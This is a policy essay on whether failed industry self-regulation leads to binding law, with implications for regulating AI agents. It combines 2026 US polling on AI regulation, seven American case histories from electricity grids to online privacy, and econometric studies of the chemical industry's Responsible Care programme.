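Americans tell pollsters they want more control over AI. From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too quick, compared with 54 percent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

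Those questions don't mention a law. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* comes closer. It reports a nationally representative survey in which 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, includes an older YouGov poll, from September 2024, in its collection *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In that poll, 72 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, a larger share than for any other industry YouGov asked about. The figure had risen 15 points in a year, when leading developers had already signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The commitments didn't stop the rise, although it might have been larger without them.

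Voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI, according to a poll published in December 2026 by Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Support for a slowdown isn't quite the same as support for binding rules, since companies could slow down by agreement, and a law on agents could require testing without slowing anyone much.

Most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest, according to Johnson (2026) in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article in Time. But many voters also distrust the government to regulate AI. In a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters, 36 percent trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI "in a way that protects the public", and 55 percent trusted it not a lot or not at all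 (Tech Oversight Project, *National Tracking Poll #2512120*, 2026). The Tech Oversight Project, which sponsored the survey, campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and naming the president in the question probably drew out opinions about him as well as about regulation.

Polls that named the parties had similar results. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026, and 57 percent thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they trusted neither party to handle the problems AI would cause. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. So a good part of the public seems to want rules from institutions it expects to write them badly, and could believe both that law is coming and that it will be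 poor.

### Why a majority in a poll may not produce a law

Legislators respond to the issues that decide votes, which a poll on one subject doesn't measure. A voter can want strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate who opposes them, because the candidate has a better plan for prices. Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025) polled 1,500 people in early December and found that 25 percent named inflation and the economy as their top concern, up from 17 percent in October. Priorities that shift this much in two months are weak evidence of how people will vote on AI in two years.

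Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, predicts in *2028* (2026) that AI will be "the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election." Likely candidates have so far been reluctant to take positions on it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that potential Democratic contenders dodged reporters' questions about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause AI. Since neither party has a clear lead on AI, neither may expect to lose many votes by doing nothing. Members of Congress have nonetheless put forward several serious bills.

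Poll wording can make support for regulation look firmer than it is. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of American voters call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That question combines two subjects, so someone who cares only about jobs would also say yes. It also doesn't make respondents choose between AI and other issues, so they can call any number of plans important.

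Headline figures can leave out information too. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) cites the institute's earlier report that Americans want AI safeguards "by a 9-to-1 margin". That ratio could mean 90 percent against 10, or 45 percent against 5 with half the public undecided, and a legislator would treat the two very differently. Even similar questions can produce different numbers. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported a survey, in the same month as the AP-NORC poll, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points fewer than in the AP-NORC sample of all adults.

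None of these questions requires people to weigh a particular law against its drawbacks. Someone who wants companies to report accidents and someone who wants to ban agents that spend money would both tell a pollster they support "regulation", but they might oppose each other's bills.

Opinion can also change suddenly. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where views on regulation have reacted strongly to perceived risk and prominent events. A serious accident involving an agent could, at least for a while, make AI a deciding issue for voters who now rank it below prices. A poll taken before the accident would not have predicted that change.

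## Case histories: when failures of self-regulation led to law, and when they did not

Other industries have had accidents and scandals of the kind that change public opinion, and official reports and histories record what legislatures did afterwards. Binding rules followed in American electricity, company auditing and offshore drilling. In nuclear power, video games, genetic research and online privacy, self-governance survived or Congress passed no general law.

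### Electricity

North American power companies share connected grids, so a fault at one company can black out its neighbours. In November 1965 a blackout cut off 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Two years later, a bill in Congress proposed a council to coordinate the companies. The bill failed, but it spurred the industry to create its own council in 1968, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), according to NERC's *Milestones*. The council wrote standards for planning and running the grid. Compliance relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) by First and Faugust, two lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

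Later blackouts changed little. After New York City lost power in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary standards, but the government never proposed any. Two large blackouts in the western states in 1996 led some companies there to agree to pay fines if they broke certain standards.

By then NERC itself wanted a law. Its board had declared in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory, but had no power to enforce it. In 1997 a panel appointed by NERC and a Department of Energy task force both concluded that voluntary rules would not hold as companies began to compete. The task force's position paper, *Maintaining Bulk-Power Reliability Through Use of a Self-Regulating Organization* (Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, 1997), proposed that the industry's body run the system under FERC's oversight.

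Public Utilities Fortnightly (1998) quoted an industry representative as saying of the problem, "if we let it slide, something will happen and it will be corrected". The same person then gave the usual reason for acting first: "do you want the government to do it?" In February 1999 NERC's board approved a draft law with broad support from utilities and large customers. Members of Congress put the text into several bills to restructure the electricity market, but none passed.

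On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio left about 50 million people without power. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006). Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly. For example, after losing a line, the Ohio company FirstEnergy did not make the grid safe against the loss of another within the required 30 minutes. The task force called the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts. NERC's standards had been legally binding in Ontario since 2002, but they were not binding in Ohio, so Ontario's rules did not protect it from FirstEnergy's violations.

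Even then, Congress took two years to act, although the industry supported the draft. The text was part of a much larger energy bill, which stalled in the Senate in November 2003, largely over legal protection for makers of a petrol additive. The Energy Policy Act passed in the summer of 2005 with NERC's text in it "almost verbatim", according to First and Faugust.

FERC then certified NERC as the standard-setter. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of NERC's 107 proposed standards and required significant improvements to 56 of those 83. Compliance became mandatory on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. This is co-regulation, since NERC still writes the standards and FERC approves them or orders changes.

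First and Faugust describe early enforcement as "rigorous to a fault", with long paperwork for every violation, however small. NERC and FERC later moved to a system that focuses on serious risks. First and Faugust work for FERC and have reason to present the arrangement as a success, which makes their criticism of its early years more credible.

### Company auditing

Since the 1930s, federal law has required American companies that sell shares to the public to have independent auditors check their accounts. In the 1970s the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, and Congress learned that companies had hidden foreign bribes from their auditors. Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings in 1977 on whether auditors needed federal regulation. The AICPA, the profession's association, responded by setting up its own scheme, which Charles Bowsher told Congress in March 2002 was created "as an alternative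 to legislation".

Bowsher chaired the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the scheme. The scheme relied mainly on peer review, in which one accounting firm examined another's quality controls. He thought the early reviews had brought major improvements, but he wanted Congress to replace the system. The firms controlled his board's funding and had once cut it off to restrict the board's work. Disciplinary investigators couldn't compel anyone to testify, and they waited for lawsuits to finish before acting.

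Peer reviewers also skipped audits that were under investigation or in litigation, which were the ones most likely to be bad. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest peer review. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, which gave the firm a strong reason not to upset its client.

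Many such failures came before Enron. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* traces the demand for independent oversight to the collapse of an oil and mining company in 1965 and describes the reform as taking more than 30 years. According to Bowsher, as late as August 2000 neither his board nor a panel of auditing experts thought Congress was likely to act.

After Enron, nineteen congressional committees and subcommittees held hearings. The Congressional Record (2002) notes that the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June 2002. But the accounting lobby and many Republicans resisted it so strongly that it might never have reached the Senate floor, according to The Independent's *WorldCom disaster seals the fate of US accounting firms*. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed huge accounting improprieties. The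 SEC Historical Society says Republican resistance weakened as elections approached. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement and eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

The Act created a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It also barred auditors from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators*. In April 2003 the PCAOB adopted all of the AICPA's auditing standards as interim rules. Daniel Goelzer, a member of the new board, described them as "written in disappearing ink". Replacing them was slow, and in 2015 the staff were still reorganising more than 1,000 pages of interim and newer standards.

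The PCAOB's early work gives critics of imposed rules some support. Companies said that audits under its standard on internal financial controls cost more than they were worth, and after three years the board replaced the standard with a simpler one. A mistake in the Act itself was harder to correct. The Act keeps disciplinary proceedings secret until a final decision, which encourages accused firms to drag out their cases. The SEC Historical Society reports that the board decided in 2010 to ask Congress to change this, and that Congress did nothing.

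A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice under existing criminal law, not the new law, and its business collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

### Offshore drilling

Britain, Norway and Canada changed how they regulated offshore oil after accidents in the 1980s. They set minimum standards and required each company to identify the risks of its own installation and show that it could manage them. The United States kept detailed government rules and inspections alongside voluntary industry practices, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

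In 1991 the American regulator, the Minerals Management Service, raised the idea of requiring safety-management plans. In 1993 the industry's association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), published a voluntary version, Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75). The presidential commission that later investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster found that the first edition did not cover drilling rigs, according to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. Oil Change International campaigns against fossil fuels, but it was quoting the commission.

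The regulator returned to the idea in June 2009, proposing a rule to make four parts of such a plan compulsory. BP wrote that September to oppose it, arguing that voluntary programmes were working well. On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. That October the Interior Department made all of RP 75 compulsory, rather than only the four parts proposed the year before.

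This response was fast largely because Congress didn't have to vote. The department already had legal power over offshore safety, as well as a draft rule and an industry text that it could incorporate by reference. A broader drilling bill passed the House in July 2010 but died in the Senate.

Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission thought API's work as the industry's chief lobbyist compromised its role as a reliable standard-setter. API had fought for years to keep the approach in RP 75 from becoming compulsory. The National Academies recount that the commission also found the regulator's existing rules inadequate for deepwater drilling, and its staff too few and too inexperienced to enforce them. The disaster therefore discredited both the voluntary practices and the imposed rules.

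The industry kept its influence after RP 75 became binding. The industry's own text became law, and API's new Center for Offshore Safety later took on a role in accrediting the auditors who check companies against it.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within nine months the nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the industry's belief that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all plants, which gave good operators a strong reason to pressure bad ones.

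INPO can do more than persuade its members. All American nuclear utilities belong to it, so none can free ride by staying out. Its rating of a plant affects the owner's insurance premium and coverage, according to slides from the think tank CSIS. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the owner's top executives and directors.

The CSIS slides compare a typical plant in the 1980s with one 30 years after INPO began. Output rose from 63 percent of the plant's maximum to 91 percent. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' exposure to radiation fell by about five sixths. The comparison doesn't isolate INPO's contribution, because owners also made more money by running their plants better, and the government tightened its rules at the same time.

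INPO has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public regulator with the power to close plants. The government issued new regulations over several years after the accident, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* traces them up to 1985. The NRC's power to close plants mattered at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where INPO had long criticised the management without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the utility's directors, and the company's top executives left.

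James Ellis, a former head of INPO, told an audience at Stanford that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient". In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught. INPO also keeps its plant ratings confidential, which probably makes operators more candid but prevents the public from checking its work.

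### Video games

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which players could tear out an opponent's spine. Two months later Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission on ratings, but it gave the industry time to produce an acceptable system first. Sega already rated its own games, but Nintendo wouldn't use a competitor's system. Under the threat of a law, the companies formed a trade association and launched a common rating board, the ESRB, in September 1994, and Congress dropped the bill.

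Age ratings on games work only if shops enforce them. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent unaccompanied children to buy games rated for people aged 17 and over, and 85 percent of them succeeded. When it repeated the test in 2012, 13 percent succeeded. No federal law required shops to refuse these sales, although the FTC kept up the pressure through public reports.

Video game ratings are probably the clearest success among the seven cases at forestalling law, but the US Constitution helped. Several states passed laws against selling violent games to children, and the courts struck them down. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that California's law violated free speech, and noted that the voluntary ratings already achieved much of what the law was meant to do. Courts would probably have overturned a strict federal law too, so the lack of one is little evidence of how good the ratings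 are. Rating a game is also simpler than testing an AI agent, because a reviewer can watch the violent parts before the game goes on sale.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists, worried that it could create dangerous microbes, asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grant, but companies that used their own money had no federal obligation to follow them.

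This gap worried members of Congress, who introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Some would have extended the guidelines to everyone, and Senator Edward Kennedy's would have set up a national commission to regulate the research. Many biologists lobbied against the bills. New evidence supported their case, including experiments suggesting that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria could not easily survive in the human gut. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and none of the bills became law.

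Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH certified it as safe. The journal *Science* exposed the breach in September 1977, while Congress was still considering the bills, and a Senate subcommittee questioned those involved. But nobody had fallen ill, and the bills still failed.

From 1978 NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. Of the seven cases, this one best supports the argument that statutes adapt too slowly, because a law that fixed the precautions of 1976 would have become needlessly strict within a few years. It is weaker support for self-regulation, because a public agency issued and revised the guidelines and could cut off funding to anyone who disobeyed them. Some local governments also passed laws. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines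 binding on all laboratories in the city.

### Online privacy

In 1998 the FTC found that only 14 percent of the commercial websites it sampled posted anything about what they did with personal information. Within months, Congress passed a law to protect the privacy of children under 13, but it left adults to self-regulation. In 2000 the FTC found that only 20 percent of the sites in its random sample even partly met all four of its standards, which covered notice, choice, access and security. The commissioners then voted three to two to ask Congress for a general privacy law. A new chairman dropped the request the following year.

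Twenty-six years later the United States still has no such law. In June 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the latest attempt, the SECURE Data Act, which would let people delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising. Members of both parties agreed that the bill was friendly to business, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). They disagreed about whether that was good and about a clause that would override state laws.

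Congress has found it easier to legislate on children's privacy, but still difficult. The House passed a new children's online privacy and safety bill in June 2026, but important senators already opposed it as too weak on large technology companies (Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*). In September a House subcommittee postponed a proposed ban on social media for children and advanced a consent requirement instead (Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026).

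Although there is no federal statute, twenty-two states have passed their own privacy laws. A company that expected deadlock in Congress to spare it from regulation would now face many different sets of rules. Some businesses support a federal law largely because it would replace the state laws.

### How well the prediction fits

The table compares the seven cases. "Delay" is measured from the disaster or, if there was none, from the first official call for a law.

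| Case | Visible disaster | Existing regulator | Draft law ready | Organised opposition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Blackout of 2003 | FERC, without clear power over reliability | Yes, since 1999 | Little to this part of the energy bill | 2 years to the Act, nearly 4 to binding standards |
| Auditing | Enron, then WorldCom | SEC | Not before Enron; a bill was out of committee before WorldCom | Strong until WorldCom | 8 months |
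| Offshore drilling | Deepwater Horizon | Minerals Management Service | Yes, a rule proposed in 2009 | Strong before the disaster | 6 months, without a new statute |
| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island | NRC | Less needed, because the NRC could already make rules | Industry accepted INPO and the NRC together | INPO in 9 months; new NRC rules over several years |
| Video games | None | None for content | Yes, in 1994 | Industry, with free-speech law on its side | No federal law |
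| Recombinant DNA | None | NIH, over those it funded | Yes, in 1977 | Strong, from scientists | No federal law |
| Online privacy | None by 2000; large data breaches later | FTC, with limited powers | Several bills since 2000 | Strong, plus disputes between the parties | No general federal law after 26 years |

Online privacy is the only clear counterexample to the prediction that failed self-governance leads to law. A federal agency documented the failure and asked for a statute, but Congress didn't pass one. The other three cases without a new statute are weaker tests because government rules tightened after Three Mile Island, and the video-game industry fixed its problem before Congress voted. In genetic research, the feared harm never appeared.

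The three cases that fit the prediction support it less strongly over a longer period. A visible disaster preceded the binding rules in all three, but similar earlier disasters had not led to such rules. Electricity had major blackouts in 1965, 1977 and 1996, none of which led to binding federal standards, and auditing had decades of scandals before Enron. One difference in 2003 and 2010 was that officials or the industry had already written the rules. In 2002, the Senate's bill had left committee a week before WorldCom's disclosure, so Congress had a bill ready that it would not have had a year earlier.

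A ready draft isn't enough to get a law passed either, as the failed bills of 1967, 1977 and 1994 show. Without a disaster, opponents had time to organise, or the industry had time to offer an alternative. Opposition also matters less when an agency can act without new legislation. The Interior Department took six months to impose binding rules on the whole offshore industry, whereas Congress took two years to pass an electricity law that most of the industry wanted. Congress has given no agency general authority over AI agents, so a federal response to a failure involving them would probably require a new law and take longer.

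The threat of law alone was often enough to make industries govern themselves, as economic models of forestalling regulation predict. The bill of 1967 led to NERC, the Metcalf hearings led to peer review of auditors, the regulator's proposal of 1991 led to RP 75, and Lieberman's bill led to the ESRB. Once self-governance began, binding rules took another 39 years in electricity, 25 in auditing and 17 in offshore drilling, and video games still have none after 32 years.

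Peer review of auditors was weak, yet it may have helped to hold off a law for a quarter of a century. This undercuts the threat of regulation as an argument for strong self-governance, because an executive who expects to retire within ten years could reasonably conclude that a weak scheme would do. A better argument for a strong scheme is that it might prevent the disaster itself, which in this case brought down Arthur Andersen before the new regulator had started work.

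The cases also bear on whether imposed rules are worse than industry standards. In electricity, auditing and offshore drilling, the first binding rules were mostly the industry's own standards with penalties added. In 1998 an industry representative asked his colleagues whether they wanted the government to do it, and the government mostly had them do it themselves. The law added the power to make everyone comply, which the voluntary schemes had lacked.

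When regulators adopt an industry's rules, they also adopt the rules' faults. FERC ordered improvements to 56 of NERC's 83 standards, which suggests that many were not good enough to enforce as written. Rules that officials later wrote themselves have a mixed record. The PCAOB's standard on internal controls was expensive, but the board fixed it in three years, not much slower than many industry committees. These cases do not show how much harm the binding rules prevented, which researchers have studied more closely for boilers, cars and aircraft.

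### Why famous disasters mislead

People remember Enron partly because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed it. A failure that led to no law is less likely to get an official inquiry or a book, so anyone who looks for cases in histories will find a disproportionate number that ended in law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-governance fails visibly in 100 industries and a law follows in 10 of them. Historians cover 9 of those 10 failures and 9 of the other 90. Someone who read all 18 histories would find that law followed in half of them, when the true rate is one in ten.

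The bias can also run the other way and make self-governance look more effective than it is. Advocates cite INPO because it is an unusual success, while historians seldom write about industry schemes that did nothing. Failures that no outsider discovers are missing from the record altogether. If *Science* had not reported a breach of the NIH guidelines in 1977, for example, early compliance with them would look better than it was.

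The count also depends on how a case is defined. The table lists electricity as a single failure that led to a law. But NERC's timeline lists five major blackouts between 1965 and 2003, and only the last led to mandatory standards, so counting blackouts instead of industries would give one law for five failures.

Three of the seven failures led to law, but the sample is too small and selective to put the chance of that outcome at 43 percent. Even if the seven were a random sample of independent cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 10 to 82 percent. They aren't random, since they include well-known examples of both outcomes, and they aren't independent, since NERC modelled its plan for a body with legal powers on the ones that already policed stockbrokers. All seven also come from the United States, most of them from a time when Congress passed major laws more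 easily than it does now.

Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions. Even if a disaster, a regulator, a draft rule and opposition are each recorded only as present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, more than twice the number of cases. The Deepwater Horizon case had a disaster, a regulator with legal power and a draft rule, so we can't tell from it whether the rule would have come without one of them.

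Case histories are better at showing how a law came about than how often failure leads to law. The Senate bill on auditing was in doubt in early June 2002 and became law by the end of July. Contemporary reports and later histories both attribute the change to the WorldCom scandal, which is good evidence of why Congress acted. To estimate how often failure leads to law, a researcher would have to list industries before knowing what happened to them, decide in advance what counts as a failure, and follow all of them for the same number of years.

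## Statistical studies of voluntary safety programmes

The history of one industry, such as nuclear power under INPO, can't easily show whether a voluntary programme changed how companies behaved, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. When only some of an industry's companies join a programme, researchers can compare members with non-members. The chemical industry's Responsible Care has probably been studied this way more than any other programme, and most of the results count against self-governance.

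### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

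Responsible Care began as a set of management-based rules. Its six codes listed more than 100 practices but set no targets. Under the pollution code, companies were expected to make "ongoing reduction" of waste, which they could achieve by using less paper in their offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

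*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with the rest of the industry. It used the toxic releases that federal law requires plants to report, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of those companies were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each according to the spill size that triggers emergency duties under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

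Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In King and Lenox's simpler calculation, members improved more slowly. A stricter calculation, which removes lasting differences between companies, gave a result too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That calculation relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme did harm, though they are more confident that it did no good.

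Members could still truthfully report progress, because the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it did some good that wouldn't show up in a comparison of members with non-members.

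Membership could also make a company less careful. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. Critics may leave a member alone, and if it has an accident, it can point to its membership as evidence that it took care.

### The problem of who chooses to join

Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can mislead, because the companies that join may already differ from those that don't. A company that struggles to cut pollution may join for help, which makes the programme look less effective than it is. Another may already plan to cut pollution and join for the publicity, which makes the programme look more effective. Researchers can adjust for a company's size or sector, but not for plans they can't observe.

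Comparing whole industries would have the same problem. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public thinks lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

The usual correction is to find an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join the programme but has no other effect on the plant being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey does not itself clean up the Louisiana plant. Researchers can therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to predict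 whether a given plant is in the programme, and then check whether plants with a higher predicted chance of membership pollute less. The prediction leaves out the plant's own circumstances, so they can't distort the result in the usual way. For companies with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

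*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this correction to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of that decline.

The correction depends on an assumption that the data can't fully test. The programme would look better than it is if Dow learned something in New Jersey and used it to clean up in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana. An earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found an increase only in some calculations, of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution relative to a plant's workforce. The exact figure of 15.9 percent is therefore somewhat uncertain, but neither version found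 that the programme made the average member's plants cleaner.

### Programmes with outside checks

Some voluntary programmes have better results. One is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes a process and sets no limit on emissions, but a plant needs an independent audit to be certified. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reviews the evidence and cites two studies, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), in which plants improved their environmental performance after adopting the standard. Toffel found the benefit mainly among early adopters.

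It is less clear whether the government's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut 17 toxic chemicals, succeeded. According to Innes and Sam, Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that the programme led to large reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after accounting for trends that also affected non-participants.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes have an impartial way to judge compliance and an outside power that can discipline members, either campaign groups or the threat of regulation. More successful programmes often use third parties to judge compliance. Responsible Care at first had neither impartial judging nor outside discipline. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies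 that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

The association then decided to require outside certification. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the association was answering critics by pointing to its new management system and third-party security checks. From 2005, members had to have an independent auditor certify their management systems. The first deadline was the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certification every three years. King, citing a federal report, says his research with Lenox directly helped the programme "achieve its promise".

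Later studies don't support that. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

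Responsible Care is in one way a better test of outside audits than ISO 14001, because the chemical association made every member get certified or leave. Plants that apply for an ISO certificate probably expect to pass, so some of ISO 14001's apparent success may come from which plants applied. But Responsible Care's certificate covers a company's management system, and a plant with well-kept procedures can still have high emissions. The timing may also have mattered, since Li and colleagues report that by 2002 the association recognised that government rules had caught up with the programme's requirements.

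### Plants that promised to audit themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied how regulators affect self-regulation. They followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would audit themselves. The agency reduces fines for companies that find, report and fix their own violations.

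Plants followed through on the promise more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, such as a warning to audit themselves or face a penalty. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

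The finding about threats fits poorly with the economic models of forestalling, in which a threat produces restraint. Those models mostly treat restraint as binding, but the plants Short and Toffel studied could promise an audit and then not do it, and those that had promised under threat failed to follow through more often.

Threats may still be useful despite this, because they may also increase the number of promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 plants promise to audit themselves without any threat and 12 of them do it. A threat brings in 20 reluctant plants, of which 4 do it. The share that follows through drops from 60 percent to 40, but the number of plants with real audits rises from 12 to 16. If the threat also made the willing plants resentful, so that only 6 of them did audits, the total would fall to 10, fewer than without a threat. Short and Toffel's interpretation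 is closer to this second case, since they think self-regulation draws on a company's sense of obligation and that enforcement can either support or undermine it. A lower rate of follow-through could result either from reluctant plants joining or from willing plants becoming resentful.

In either case, close monitoring seems to help. The video-game ratings also began under an explicit threat, and shops enforced them well only after the Federal Trade Commission had spent years making test purchases and publishing reports. A government that threatens AI developers into signing a pledge may likewise gain little from it until someone inspects them.

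The same result suggests a problem with inspecting volunteers less, a common reward for joining. Mexico's Clean Industry Program lets certified companies delay inspections and possible fines, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011). This encourages companies to join, but it may reduce the pressure on them to keep their commitments.

### What pollution data can tell us about accident risk

The main worry about AI agents is rare, serious failures, which resemble a chemical explosion more than a steady release of waste. King and Lenox studied pollution rather than accidents partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about any one company. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended that drilling companies adopt self-regulation modelled on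 Responsible Care, although nobody had tested its effect on accidents.

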